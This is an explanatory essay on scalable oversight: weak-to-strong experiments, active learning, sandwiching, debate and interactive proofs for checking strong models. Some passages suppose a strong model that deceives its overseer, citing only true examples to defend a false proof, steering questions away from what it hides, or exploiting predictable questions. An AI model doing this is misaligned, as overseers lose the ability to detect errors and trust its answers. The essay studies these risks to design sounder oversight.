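# Interactive questioning of strong AI models by their human overseers

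## Fixed labels and live questioning

Interactive questioning is a way of supervising an AI model in which the person judging its output asks it questions and can base each question on its earlier answers. In static labelling, the person looks at each case once and records a verdict without questioning the model. The two methods differ most when the model knows more about the task than the judge does. The judge's unaided verdict is then a poor guide to the truth, and the best-informed source available is the model whose work is being judged.

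Developers of language models rely heavily on human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's responses, and training makes the model produce more responses like the highly rated ones. This works as long as the raters can tell a good response from a bad one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. No rater could reliably tell whether the code follows the user's instructions or is safe to run. Researchers call the problem of supervising such models scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) defines it as the ability to give models reliable supervision, in the form of labels, reward signals or critiques, that stays effective after the models reach broadly human-level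 performance.

One influential way to study the oversight of strong AI models replaces the human overseer, the person who judges the output, with a small model. The small model labels a fixed set of cases for the strong model, the system under supervision, without any questioning. A human overseer could question the strong model, so the results may make human oversight look weaker than it is.

### The weak-to-strong experiment

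In 2023 nobody had a broadly superhuman model to practise on, so Burns and colleagues at OpenAI built an analogous setup from existing models. They split a dataset with known correct answers in half and fine-tuned a small pretrained model on the first half, using the correct answers. This model, the weak supervisor, learned the task but made many mistakes. They then ran it on the second half, whose answers it had not seen, and kept its predictions as labels. The team recast the study's 22 language benchmarks as yes-or-no questions, and each label for these was a probability, such as 0.8 for "yes". For chess puzzles, the label was the move to which the small model gave the highest probability.

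Next they fine-tune a much larger pretrained model, the strong student, on these labels, mistakes included. Finally, for comparison, they fine-tune the large model on correct answers instead. The resulting score is the ceiling, which represents the large model's full ability on the task.

Training pushes the student to copy its supervisor, so it is not obvious that the student should ever do better. The hope that it will rests on what the large model already learned in pretraining. A model that can write complicated code presumably has some grasp of whether code does what the user asked, so it doesn't need to learn that skill from the labels, only which of its skills the task calls for.

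To measure the outcome the team uses the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) write out the formula in the conference version of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the weak supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the student has gained 15 of the 30 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so PGR is 50%. PGR is 0% when the student only matches its supervisor and 100% when it reaches the ceiling.

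On the language benchmarks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2 typically recovered about half the gap, and nearly 80% once the team added a training term that reinforced the student's confidence in its own predictions. In chess, the student recovered almost none of the gap under the smallest supervisors. On the task closest to commercial practice, predicting which of two ChatGPT responses people prefer, the student usually recovered only about 10%. Burns and colleagues conclude, especially from this last result, that plain RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

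PGR can be misleading when the supervisor also improves. Suppose questioning raises an overseer's accuracy from 60% to 75%, and a student trained on the better labels rises from 75% to 82.5%. Measured against the improved overseer, PGR is still 50%, because the student recovers 7.5 of the remaining 15 points. Measured against the unaided overseer, it is 75%. The student has improved in either case, but only its accuracy shows this unambiguously. PGR also doesn't account for how well the strong model would have done without labels. In the chess experiments, students of much weaker supervisors sometimes did worse than the same model without fine-tuning.

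### What the authors say the analogy leaves out

In their methodology section, Burns and colleagues list imitation saliency as one of two ways their setup differs from the real problem. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, so a student could learn to reproduce human errors instead of giving its own best answer. The students in the experiment had no comparable practice at predicting small models, which made it easier for them to avoid imitating those models' errors. Human errors may also differ in kind from the errors of small models. The team tested an extreme case of imitation by writing the weak label into each prompt, which made copying trivial, and average PGR under ordinary fine-tuning fell from around 0.2 to 0.002.

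The other disanalogy is pretraining leakage. The large models' pretraining data included human-level work on many of these tasks, such as answers to science questions on online forums, so the labels may have drawn out something that was directly in that data. Superhuman knowledge might have no written precedent and might be harder to draw out. As a partial check, the team used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise a newer vision model pretrained without classification labels. AlexNet scored 56.6%, the student 64.2% and the ceiling 74.9%, which gives a PGR of 41.5%. This result is reassuring about leakage, at least for images.

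The authors say that both disanalogies could make their results too optimistic. They do not list the lack of any exchange between supervisor and student, which, if it matters, would make the results too pessimistic. They do not claim that their list is complete, and they ask other researchers to look for more disanalogies.

The team did discuss interaction, however. In their review of earlier work, they distinguish methods that improve human supervision, such as having models critique other models' outputs, from their own aim of getting a model to generalize beyond the supervision it receives. Late in the discussion, they describe scalable oversight methods as ones in which the weak supervisor interacts with the strong model to improve its supervision, and call these methods complementary to theirs. An appendix mentions that people might query a strong model by hand as an "oracle", but only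 after training has elicited the relevant capability. The team seems to have treated interaction as a separate line of research, without considering whether a supervisor that can't interact with the strong model is a poor stand-in for a human one.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* lists as an advantage of its setup that experiments run quickly because they need no human participants. Even when it suggests human supervisors for future work, it proposes third-grade children who would supply labels. Jan Leike, a co-author, is more explicit about the role of humans in a companion post, *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*. He writes that the supervision should eventually come from humans and sketches several ways to combine the two approaches, such as training a strong model on human judgments of debates.

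OpenAI encouraged others to use the setup by offering open-source code and a $10 million grants programme, which Burns, Leike and colleagues announced in *Weak to strong generalization*. Later work has changed how the labels are used more than where they come from. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), the strong model learns how much weight to give each of several weak annotators. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, drop the weak labels for questions that the strong model can probably answer alone. Researchers have also studied the supervisor's mistakes, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that the similarity between supervisor and student strongly predicts how much the student gains.

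### One proof under both kinds of supervision

In a hypothetical exchange, a strong model claims to have proved that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 upwards, and supplies two pages of argument. The claim is false, but the overseer knows only school mathematics and has little chance of finding the faulty line by reading the argument.

Under static labelling, the overseer receives the claim and its two-page proof and returns one number, the probability that the proof is correct. The overseer reads the proof, tries the formula for n = 0 to 10, gets a prime every time (41, 43, 47 and so on) and records 0.8. Training then moves the strong model towards that 0.8. Line 12 may have looked suspicious, but the overseer can act on that only by lowering the number slightly.

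Under interactive questioning, the overseer can go to line 12, which states that no smaller number ever divides the result, and ask why 41 never does. The model replies that 41 would divide the result whenever it divides n(n + 1). The overseer asks for the smallest n above 0 for which that happens, and the model answers 40. The formula then gives 40 × 41 + 41 = 41 × 41 = 1,681. Anyone can confirm this with a calculator, and the overseer lowers the label to 0.

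The conversation could have gone badly. The formula yields a prime for every n from 0 to 39, so a model with some reason to defend its proof could have left the overseer at 0.95 by offering only true examples.

The successful version combines three functions of questioning that can occur separately. One is to allocate the overseer's judgments, as when the overseer examined line 12 rather than the routine lines around it or ten more small values of n. Allocation can happen without a conversation. In active learning, a learner chooses which examples people should label, and the people may label them without asking anything.

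Questioning can also give the overseer new information. The overseer did not know that 40 was the number to try, and the model supplied it. This is the most direct way to narrow the knowledge gap between them, but it makes the overseer dependent on the model they are scrutinizing.

The overseer therefore needs to check what the model supplies. Here the overseer could do this alone, with a multiplication. Where no such independent test exists, the overseer can compare the model's answers with each other. In Leike's description of cross-examination, the answers should agree when someone asks the same question in different ways, especially if the model cannot carry information from one questioning to the next.

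Bowman and colleagues take from Ajeya Cotra an example of importing and checking that doesn't end in so convenient a calculation. A language model has absorbed far more medical research than any one clinician has, but also outdated and debunked research and uninformed social media posts. People with no medical training want sound advice from it but aren't allowed to consult doctors or the medical literature. They could ask the question in many different ways and accept only answers that the model gives consistently and supports with consistent, reasonable-sounding evidence. Bowman and colleagues warn that this would not always work. A model that has thoroughly absorbed a popular medical error may repeat it however the question is worded.

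### Sandwiching, consultancy and debate

The medical example illustrates sandwiching, an experimental design that Cotra proposed in 2021. Non-experts oversee a model that is more capable than they are at some task but less capable than experts. The non-experts may use the model in almost any way they like, but they get no help from the experts. At the end, the experts grade the result, or the researchers check it against known answers.

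In consultancy, a model argues for an answer the experimenters assigned to it, right or wrong, and a judge questions the model before deciding on an answer. The judge cannot treat the model's apparent conviction as evidence, because the model would argue just as hard for the other answer. In open consultancy, the model chooses which answer to defend.

In debate, two models argue for opposing answers before a judge. Each has an incentive to expose weaknesses in the other's case, so a well-informed opponent can raise objections the judge would not have thought of. Bowman and colleagues note that prompting can only approximate the full protocol, which requires training the models against each other.

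Sandwiching is a way to grade oversight, while consultancy and debate are ways to conduct it, so an experiment can use a sandwiching design to test either protocol.

### The argument

The case for thinking that fixed-label experiments understate human oversight has five premises.

1. Human overseers can question the strong model, whereas the weak supervisors in these experiments only label.
2. Questioning can in principle establish things that a label from the same overseer cannot.
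3. People can carry out the questioning that this requires.
4. The strong model cannot turn the exchange to its own advantage.
5. The gain survives training, so that a strong model trained on the overseer's better judgments ends up better itself.

Therefore, fixed-label results understate what human oversight can achieve.

"Understate" has a definite meaning only if the comparison keeps the overseer and the strong model the same, changes only whether the overseer may ask questions, and measures the strong model's accuracy after training. Comparing a person who asks questions with a small model that provides labels would mix the effect of questioning with every other difference between people and small models.

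The second premise is about what is possible with ideal play. A method of questioning might be able to expose any false claim and still require more than real overseers can do, such as asking hundreds of precise questions or sensing which answer to doubt. The third premise is therefore separate and needs evidence from people. Bowman and colleagues offer some early evidence, since their participants did better with an unreliable chat assistant than without it.

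The fourth premise concerns a risk that the fixed-label setup largely excludes. In that setup, the weak supervisor finishes its labels without hearing from the student, so the student cannot influence them. In the alignment plan they outline, Burns and colleagues also assume that pretrained base models are not deceptive. When the overseer asks questions, the strong model's replies become part of the evidence for the verdict, and the model can tailor them to the doubts the overseer has voiced. If the premise fails, questioning could leave the overseer worse off than labelling without questions would have.

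The main finding of the weak-to-strong experiments is that students do better than the labels they are trained on. If they simply reproduced those labels, the fifth premise would be trivial. Some of the errors that questioning would remove may be ones the student already overcomes by itself, so the overseer's accuracy could rise a good deal while the trained model's hardly changed. The trained model would gain more if questioning removed the systematic mistakes that students tend to copy.

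## Choosing which cases the overseer judges

An overseer has time for only a limited number of judgments, and the strong model learns more from some than from others. Active learning can select the informative cases, unlike training on a fixed dataset. In weak-to-strong training, the strong model is the learner, so it chooses which cases to ask about and the overseer answers. These roles are reversed in the exchange about prime numbers.

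### What a learner can ask

In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) defines six kinds of query and works out how many queries a learner needs for various tasks. In one of her examples, a learner has to find out when one poker hand beats another. In a membership query, the learner presents a single case, such as a pair of twos against a pair of jacks, and the teacher says whether the first hand wins. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete rule, such as "the first hand wins if it contains two or three cards of equal value". The teacher either confirms the rule or gives a counterexample, such as the twos against the jacks, where the first hand fits the rule but loses.

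The other four kinds of query also concern whole rules. The learner can ask whether its rule picks out only winning pairs of hands (a subset query), all of them (superset), none of them (disjointness) or every losing pair (exhaustiveness).

With equivalence queries, a learner can narrow a million candidate rules down to one in about 20 queries. Each time, it proposes a composite rule that decides every case by a majority vote of the remaining candidates, so any counterexample refutes at least half of them. But the teacher has to find a counterexample to any faulty rule. Angluin thinks it may be unreasonable to expect this of a human expert and suggests testing the rule on random cases instead. Membership queries are easier for an expert to answer, but the learner may struggle to construct the case it wants to ask about. Angluin's example is a system that would have to produce a realistic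 X-ray showing exactly the features in question.

For some problems, the choice of question hardly matters. If the unknown rule picks out a single string of n binary digits, an unhelpful but truthful teacher can answer membership and equivalence queries so that each one eliminates only one string, and the learner may need 2ⁿ − 1 of them. An overseer would face much the same problem with a program that misbehaves on one secret 20-digit binary input, and would need more than a million tests in the worst case. By Angluin's figures, random sampling needs far fewer samples, a number that grows only in proportion to n, but the resulting rule is only probably approximately correct. A rule that is wrong about one very rare input still counts as approximately correct, even if that input is the dangerous one.

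### Searching for a cut-off

For problems between these extremes, choosing cases well greatly reduces the number the overseer has to judge. Suppose a student model has to learn the daily dose, between 0 and 100 mg, above which a medicine is unsafe. The overseer can say whether any single dose is safe, and the student must narrow the cut-off to an interval 1 mg wide.

If the doses are chosen at random, the gap between the highest dose labelled safe and the lowest labelled unsafe averages about 200/n mg after n labels, so an average gap of 1 mg takes about 200 labels. With binary search, the student asks about 50 mg, then about the middle of the remaining interval, and so on. After seven answers the gap is 100/128 mg, or about 0.8 mg. Narrowing the gap to 0.1 mg takes ten times as many labels with random doses and three more with binary search.

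All this assumes that the overseer is always right. If each answer has a 20% chance of being wrong, all seven are right only 21% of the time (0.8⁷). An error at the first step is the worst, because the search never returns to the half it discarded. *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2015) describes this problem for generalized binary search. The method exponentially reduces the number of labels needed when some rule fits every label. When no rule does, which is the realistic case, it can settle on the wrong answer however many labels it collects.

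Repetition helps if the errors are independent. The student can ask each question seven times and take the majority answer, which is wrong only if at least four of the seven replies are:

P(majority wrong) = Σ C(7, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8⁷⁻ᵏ for k = 4 to 7, or about 3.3%

The whole search now takes 49 judgments and gets every step right about 79% of the time. That compares well with labeling 200 randomly chosen cases, where about 40 of the labels would be wrong.

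But people who hold a false belief don't make independent errors. Suppose the true cut-off is 70 mg and the overseer is convinced it is 60. The overseer will call 65 mg unsafe every time, and the search will end very close to 60. If the overseer's replies are wrong for 20% of cases but always the same for a given case, repeating the questions leaves the error rate at 20%.

*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) puts each question to a weak supervisor in several wordings, drops or downweights labels where the answers vary, and reports gains on four datasets. However, a mistake the supervisor makes under every wording would still look reliable. Asking different people is a better way to get independent errors, although it has its own drawbacks. In *Optimizing Resources for On-the-Fly Label Estimation with Multiple Unknown Medical Experts* (2025), an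 algorithm that sought more opinions on harder cases was as accurate as getting a fixed number of opinions per case, at a much lower cost. Beyond a certain point, further opinions slightly lowered accuracy, probably because they came from less reliable annotators.

### A cheap labeler and an expensive one

Zhang and Chaudhuri deal with systematic errors by adding a second source of labels. In their example, a learner classifies medical images using labels from a physician, which are expensive and treated as correct, and labels from a medical resident, which are cheap but sometimes wrong. The goal is to match the physician's labels while using as few of them as possible.

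1. It considers all the classifiers that still fit the labels collected so far reasonably well. If they agree about the image, it adopts their answer and asks nobody.
2. If they disagree, a second model, the difference classifier, predicts whether the resident's label would differ from the physician's.
3. If the prediction is "different", the learner asks the physician. Otherwise it asks the resident.

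The learner can carry out the first step without listing the classifiers. It fits the best classifier it can, then fits another that must give this image the opposite label. If the second fits the existing labels almost as well as the first, the image is still in dispute.

The procedure runs in rounds, and each round halves the learner's target excess error. The range of disputed images narrows as the set of plausible classifiers does. At the start of each round, the learner gets both people's labels for a random sample of the disputed images and trains a new difference classifier on them. Training only on disputed images takes fewer of the physician's labels than training on images of every kind.

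A false alarm from the difference classifier means asking the physician one unnecessary question, but a missed difference puts the resident's mistake into the training data. Enough of these mistakes will bias the final classifier no matter how much data it gets. Zhang and Chaudhuri therefore set a hard limit on missed differences and, within that limit, minimize the number of images referred to the physician.

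Their guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error of the learned classifier ≤ error of the best available classifier + ε

where both errors are disagreements with the physician's labels, and the user sets δ and ε in advance. The guarantee requires that some difference classifier with few misses exists. This is easy to satisfy, since a classifier that always predicts a difference misses nothing, but it also refers every disputed image to the physician and saves no labels.

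The number of physician labels saved therefore depends on where the resident is reliable. It is large if the resident agrees with the physician on many of the disputed images and the difference classifier can identify those images. If the resident errs mainly on borderline images, the learner saves labels in the early rounds but hardly any later, when only borderline images remain in dispute. In the worst case, it needs about as many of the physician's labels as it would without the resident. In a favourable example with linear classifiers and d features, the main term of the bound falls from d^1.5 to d, a tenfold reduction for 100 features, ignoring constants and logarithms.

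The algorithm works better when the resident has consistent blind spots than when the resident's errors are random, whereas repetition works better on random errors. But it can handle blind spots only because the physician reveals them. A human overseer of a strong model could take either role. If the overseer is the physician and a small model is the resident, the overseer makes fewer judgments, and the small model learns to agree with the overseer, including the overseer's mistakes. If the overseer is the resident, someone else has to be the physician, and nobody can fill that role for a model that surpasses every expert.

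*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) makes the same assumption. It labels most of a dataset with an AI model's predictions and uses its limited supply of expert labels where the model is most uncertain. It bounds the number of labelling errors, counting a label as an error if it differs from what the expert would have said.

### Who picks the cases

When the overseer picks the cases, as with line 12 of the proof, the model cannot steer attention elsewhere. This works only as well as the overseer can judge where a mistake is likely to be, and that judgment is weakest in subjects where the model's knowledge far exceeds the overseer's.

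The student is better placed to know what it is unsure of. Suppose the overseer has been giving high ratings to flattering answers, and the student cannot tell whether the overseer wants flattery or is fooled by it. The student could pick a question easy enough for the overseer to check and offer two replies, one flattering and wrong, the other plain and correct. The overseer's choice would show which explanation is right, and the student could apply the lesson to questions the overseer can't check. A fixed dataset may contain no such pair. However, the overseer now sees only what the student selects, so a student with something to hide could avoid asking about it.

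A mechanical rule avoids relying on either party's judgment. One common rule refers cases on which several models disagree. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), several language models label utterances according to a codebook, a set of written definitions of the labels. For each chosen label, the procedure finds utterances to which at least one model gave that label and selects ten that cover a range of competing labels. Human experts then label these utterances and explain their decisions, without seeing which label prompted the selection. A language model revises the codebook using their answers. An error that all the models share produces no disagreement, so the rule does not make it more likely to reach an expert.

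### Selection in weak-to-strong training

Recent weak-to-strong research often involves selection, but mostly among labels that already exist. In the clearest example, Lang and colleagues train the strong model to estimate the probability that it knows the answer to a question. They train this estimate on whether the model correctly answered questions from ARC, a set of science questions with known answers, then apply it to a different benchmark. Where the estimate exceeds 0.8, the strong model trains on its own answer. Otherwise, it trains on the weak supervisor's label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

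The strong model was Qwen-14B, and the team compared their method with plain fine-tuning on weak labels and with five more elaborate training methods. The table gives the performance gap recovered (PGR).

| Benchmark | Weak supervisor | Plain fine-tuning | Best of the other five methods | Selective method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | GPT-2 | 46.0% | 61.0% | 64.8% |
| BoolQ | GPT-2 | 3.9% | 5.5% | 14.9% |
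| CosmosQA | GPT-2 | 21.4% | 30.7% | 35.2% |
| SciQ | Qwen-1.8B | 44.8% | 60.4% | 70.8% |
| BoolQ | Qwen-1.8B | 17.6% | 40.1% | 40.7% |
| CosmosQA | Qwen-1.8B | 21.2% | 36.1% | 44.6% |

The selective method scores highest in every row, but its lead over the best alternative ranges from about 10 points to less than one. Most of the benefit comes from the selection. With Qwen-1.8B as supervisor, removing the selection lowers PGR on CosmosQA from 44.6% to 21.1%, while removing only the adjustment towards similar questions lowers it to 37.7%.

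In this experiment, the weak supervisor labels the whole training set in advance, and the method then selects which of those labels to use. In principle, developers could instead run the estimate first and send the overseer only the questions the model probably can't answer, so the overseer would have fewer judgments to make.

The method also relies on having true answers, here from ARC, and on the strong model's estimate of what it knows carrying over from ARC to the new task. Lang and colleagues measured this with a score on which guessing gets 50% and perfect discrimination gets 100%. The ARC-trained estimate scored 89% on SciQ but 48%, no better than guessing, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

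Other recent methods also select among imperfect labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) learns to score how trustworthy each weak label is and keeps the highest-scoring ones. *DC-W2S* (2026) selects valuable subsets of noisy labels to train a model that grades steps of biological reasoning.

*SwS* (2025) is closer to active learning because it generates new problems in the areas where a student model does badly. In its weak-to-strong variant, the student improves even though the teacher supplying the answers is generally weaker. The procedure discards problems on which student and teacher consistently disagree. An active learner with a reliable teacher would focus on these problems, because it has the most to learn from them. But when the teacher is unreliable, a disagreement may just as easily be the teacher's mistake, and the procedure has no third party to determine which answer is right.

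A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment in which a strong student uses its weak supervisor's earlier answers to choose new cases for the supervisor to judge, with the total number of judgments fixed. Such an experiment would need few changes to the standard setup and would show directly how much the choice of cases matters.

### Questions about what a person wants

In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026), the system chooses its questions as it goes, but the questions are about the person's wishes. A non-expert has an idea for a website, and a strong model has to turn it into a product requirements document, the specification developers build from.

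The system starts from a one-line request and breaks the task into a tree with five main branches, such as core functions and business rules. Each branch ends in specific topics. For each topic, the system asks the person to choose between options or rank them, and the person may also reply that they don't care or don't know. The system then summarizes the answers, adds the summary to its record of the person's preferences and revises the rest of the tree. When no topics remain, it writes the document.

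The team tested this on 37 cases. For each case, language models wrote a requirements document based on a real website to represent what the user wanted. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, played the user, with access to this document and instructions to behave like a non-expert. The score is the share of requirements in the hidden document that the finished document satisfies, as judged by a language model.

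| Model writing the document | No questions | Ordinary dialogue | Tree of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The tree does best with all three models. The 54% improvement that Zhou and colleagues highlight is the relative gain over ordinary dialogue for Gemini, while the equivalent figure for Claude is 9%. The GPT-5 result may be overstated. Its overall score rises by 0.167 over ordinary dialogue, yet none of the five parts of the document improves by more than 0.128, and a simple average of the parts goes from 0.569 to 0.670. With Claude and Gemini, ordinary dialogue scored lower than asking nothing at all, so the benefit seems to depend on how the system organizes its questions. (The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the versions without questions ran in the companies'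 coding tools.)

Simulated users are a weaker substitute for people here than they may appear, because a simulator that has the full specification cannot be vague about its wishes the way a real client can. This is true even though DeepSeek-R1's answers matched human annotators' 68% of the time, nearly as often as the annotators matched one another (72%). The study had one real non-expert user, who worked through 10 cases with GPT-5. The scores rose as the questioning went on, which is encouraging but doesn't show that the tree works better than ordinary dialogue for real people.

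The team also trained a smaller model to ask the questions, penalizing it whenever the simulated user replied "don't care". Its average score rose only from 0.527 to 0.536, or to 0.559 when the reward also included an evaluation against the hidden document.

The experiment suits this kind of questioning because users are the authority on what they want. The system has to draw out what the user already knows but would not have thought to write down. The real user reached the limit of that knowledge in one conversation, about a tool to monitor the speed of websites. The system asked how sensitive the tool's alerts should be and what should count as slow, and the user chose "recommended" for both, which left the decisions to the model. Zhou and colleagues also warn that the accumulated record can amplify an early misunderstanding, so that the system settles firmly on the wrong goal.

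### Fewer judgments, the same knowledge

Choosing cases well can greatly reduce the number of judgments needed to learn what an overseer believes, but it can't make the overseer better informed. If the overseer believes that the medicine becomes unsafe at 60 mg when the true threshold is 70 mg, seven well-chosen questions will reveal that belief as reliably as 200 random ones, but neither set will reveal the true threshold.

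An experiment on image classification suggests how much the overseer's ability matters. In *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025), a system learns which images to classify itself and which to pass to a simulated expert. The classifier alone was right 76.3% of the time. With a strong expert, the best versions of the system gained almost 13 percentage points. With a weak expert, one of these versions scored 3.6 points below the classifier alone.

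Choosing which cases the overseer judges can still improve accuracy when the overseer is reliable only on some of them. The student in the flattery example asks about an easy question and generalizes to hard ones. Lang and colleagues ignore weak labels where the strong model is probably more accurate. Both methods depend on someone knowing which cases the overseer judges reliably, and Lang and colleagues got that knowledge from a dataset with true answers.

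Saving labels therefore does little to support the argument that fixed-label experiments understate human oversight. A small model can easily label thousands of cases, and Lang and colleagues, following the original procedure, allowed up to 10,000 weak labels per task. More labels might even do harm. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) prove for a simple form of linear regression that the student beats its teacher only with an intermediate number of weak labels, because with too many it inherits the teacher's noise. Saving labels does matter in practice because human judgments are scarce, but an overseer who is wrong about the medicine needs information about it, and the strong model may be the only available source.

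## How a weak questioner can check a strong answerer

The strong model's information is useful only if the overseer can detect falsehoods in it. Computer scientists have found ways of questioning that work however clever the liar is and however much more it knows than the questioner. In 1985, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the interactive proof, an exchange between a powerful prover, who makes a claim, and a weak verifier, who questions the prover before accepting or rejecting it. In oversight, the strong model is the prover and the overseer is the verifier.

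An interactive proof must be complete and sound. Completeness means that the verifier usually accepts a true claim if the prover answers honestly. Soundness means that the verifier rarely accepts a false claim, whatever the prover says.

### Two graphs and a coin

A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are the same up to relabelling if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. For example, a hexagon and a pair of separate triangles both have six points and six lines, but no renaming turns one into the other.

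A prover who claims that two graphs are the same can write down the renaming, and the verifier can check it line by line. It is harder to support a claim that they differ. Two graphs with 20 points allow about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ renamings, and nobody knows a kind of short written proof that works for every pair of different graphs. A verifier can test the claim by asking questions instead:

1. The verifier tosses a coin to pick one of the two graphs and keeps the choice secret.
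2. The verifier renames the points of that graph at random and sends the shuffled copy to the prover.
3. The prover has to say which graph the copy came from.

If the graphs differ, a prover with enough computing power can match the copy to its original every time. If they are the same, every possible copy is equally likely whichever graph the verifier picked, so the prover can only guess and is right half the time. The verifier rejects the claim after one wrong answer, so a false claim has a (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, chance of passing 10 rounds.

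The verifier only has to toss coins and shuffle labels, and never finds out what the difference between the graphs is.

### Why the questions must be unpredictable

The test works only if the verifier keeps the coin toss secret. A prover who knew the result could name the right graph every time, even if the two graphs were the same. In other protocols, the verifier can reveal each random choice after making it, but the prover still mustn't know a question before giving the answers that the question will test.

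Suppose the verifier follows a fixed rule that determines each question from the claim and the earlier answers. A prover who knows the rule can work through the conversation alone, choosing answers that will satisfy the verifier, and hand over the transcript. The verifier can read it, confirm that each question follows the rule, and reach the same verdict as in a live exchange. A verifier who asks predictable questions therefore can't establish anything that it couldn't establish by reading a written proof as long as the transcript.

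Human overseers may ask questions that are easy to predict. An overseer who works through a standard checklist is no better protected than one who reads a report answering the same questions. People who improvise are harder to predict, but choosing questions with a random number generator protects overseers even against a model that understands them perfectly.

Predictable questions can still be useful if the model answers them honestly, as it did in the exchange about prime numbers. The argument about transcripts is about a prover who will say anything.

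### How far questioning can reach

The best-known result about interactive proofs is IP = PSPACE, which Adi Shamir proved. IP contains the problems whose answers a verifier with limited time can check by questioning a prover. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One of them is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. Trying every line of play might take longer than the age of the universe, but the computer only has to remember the line it is examining. Because the two classes are identical, a verifier who could never work out who wins the game can still check a prover's answer. Researchers believe that written proofs cover fewer problems, though nobody has proved it.

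The main trick behind the result works even on a small sum. Suppose a prover claims that g(x, y) = x + 2y + 3xy adds up to 10 over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1. The true total is 0 + 1 + 2 + 6 = 9.

1. The verifier asks for a formula in x that already includes both values of y. The true formula is 5x + 2, which gives 2 + 7 = 9 for x = 0 and x = 1. To defend a total of 10, the prover has to offer a different line, such as 6x + 2.
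2. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 999, say x = 17. The prover's formula gives 104, while the true value is 87.
3. The verifier asks for a formula in y when x = 17. The true one is 53y + 17. The prover needs one whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 104, such as 70y + 17.
4. The verifier picks another random number, say y = 5. The prover's formula gives 367, but the verifier calculates that g(17, 5) = 282 and rejects the claim.

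Two different straight lines cross at most once, so each random number gives the prover at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping detection, or at most 0.2% over both numbers. Adding up four cases directly would be quicker, but with 30 variables there are over a billion cases, and the verifier needs only 30 rounds and one calculation at the end.

### When the task depends on human judgment

In the last step the verifier calculated g(17, 5), although the original question concerned only zeros and ones. The verifier could do this because it had the formula, but human judgment has no known formula. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the example of a model that learns to write long legal contracts. A contract is correct if a human expert would approve every passage, but having an expert read a whole contract for a single training label would cost too much.

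Chen and colleagues represent the expert as an oracle, which answers questions without revealing how it arrives at the answers. An oracle can also stand for a database or the web. The trick with random numbers fails with an oracle. Suppose x is 1 when a contract contains a certain clause and 0 when it doesn't. An expert can judge both versions of the contract, but there is no version with x = 17.

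A proof method relativizes if it works with any oracle. The method behind IP = PSPACE does not relativize. The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute holds that an interactive proof result has to relativize to be relevant to AI safety.

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no single-prover method can relativize for every computation. The difficulty arises when the result depends on every answer the oracle gives. Suppose the oracle is a human expert, and a model claims that the expert would accept all 10,000 clauses of a contract when the expert would reject one. An overseer who asks the expert about 100 random clauses will miss the bad one 99% of the time. Further conversation with the model doesn't help, because the expert's opinion of one clause need not follow from opinions of the others.

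Debate avoids this problem by adding a second prover, which can point to the bad clause. Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed in 2018 that debate with ideal play can settle every problem in PSPACE, and their result relativizes. Chen and colleagues object that debate requires two equally able models, one of which tells the truth. They look for conditions under which one untrusted model is enough.

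Their main condition is robustness. A computation is ε-robust if its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. The simplest of their protocols for this case has four steps:

1. The model carries out the whole task and records every question for the expert along with the expert's answer, which in practice it would have to predict.
2. It sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record, so that it can't change an entry later without detection.
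3. It proves by standard methods that the recorded answers lead to the claimed result. These methods work because this step doesn't involve the expert.
4. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random. The model reveals them, the expert answers the same questions, and the verifier rejects the claim if any answer differs.

Suppose a task still reaches the true result when up to a fraction ε of the recorded answers are wrong. If the claimed result is false, more than that fraction must be wrong. When ε is 5%, the verifier needs expert judgments on 40 randomly drawn answers, whether the task involves 1,000 judgments or 100,000. The probability that all 40 draws miss the errors is at most 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, and 120 draws reduce it to 0.2%.

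The fingerprint protects only against provers with realistic computing power. Chen and colleagues also have protocols that work against provers with unlimited computing power, but the verifier's running time in those protocols grows with the number of judgments in the task.

They consider robustness a natural assumption, since people make mistakes and a result that depends on a single human answer doesn't mean much. They suggest that asking several people, or rephrasing the question, could make many tasks robust. This would not help with the single bad clause. If nine experts judge each of the 10,000 clauses and the majority decides, changing five of the 90,000 answers can still change the result. The protocol would need at least 36,000 judgments, compared with the 10,000 a single expert would make by reading the whole contract. The robustness assumption suits questions about overall quality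 much better than searches for one dangerous flaw.

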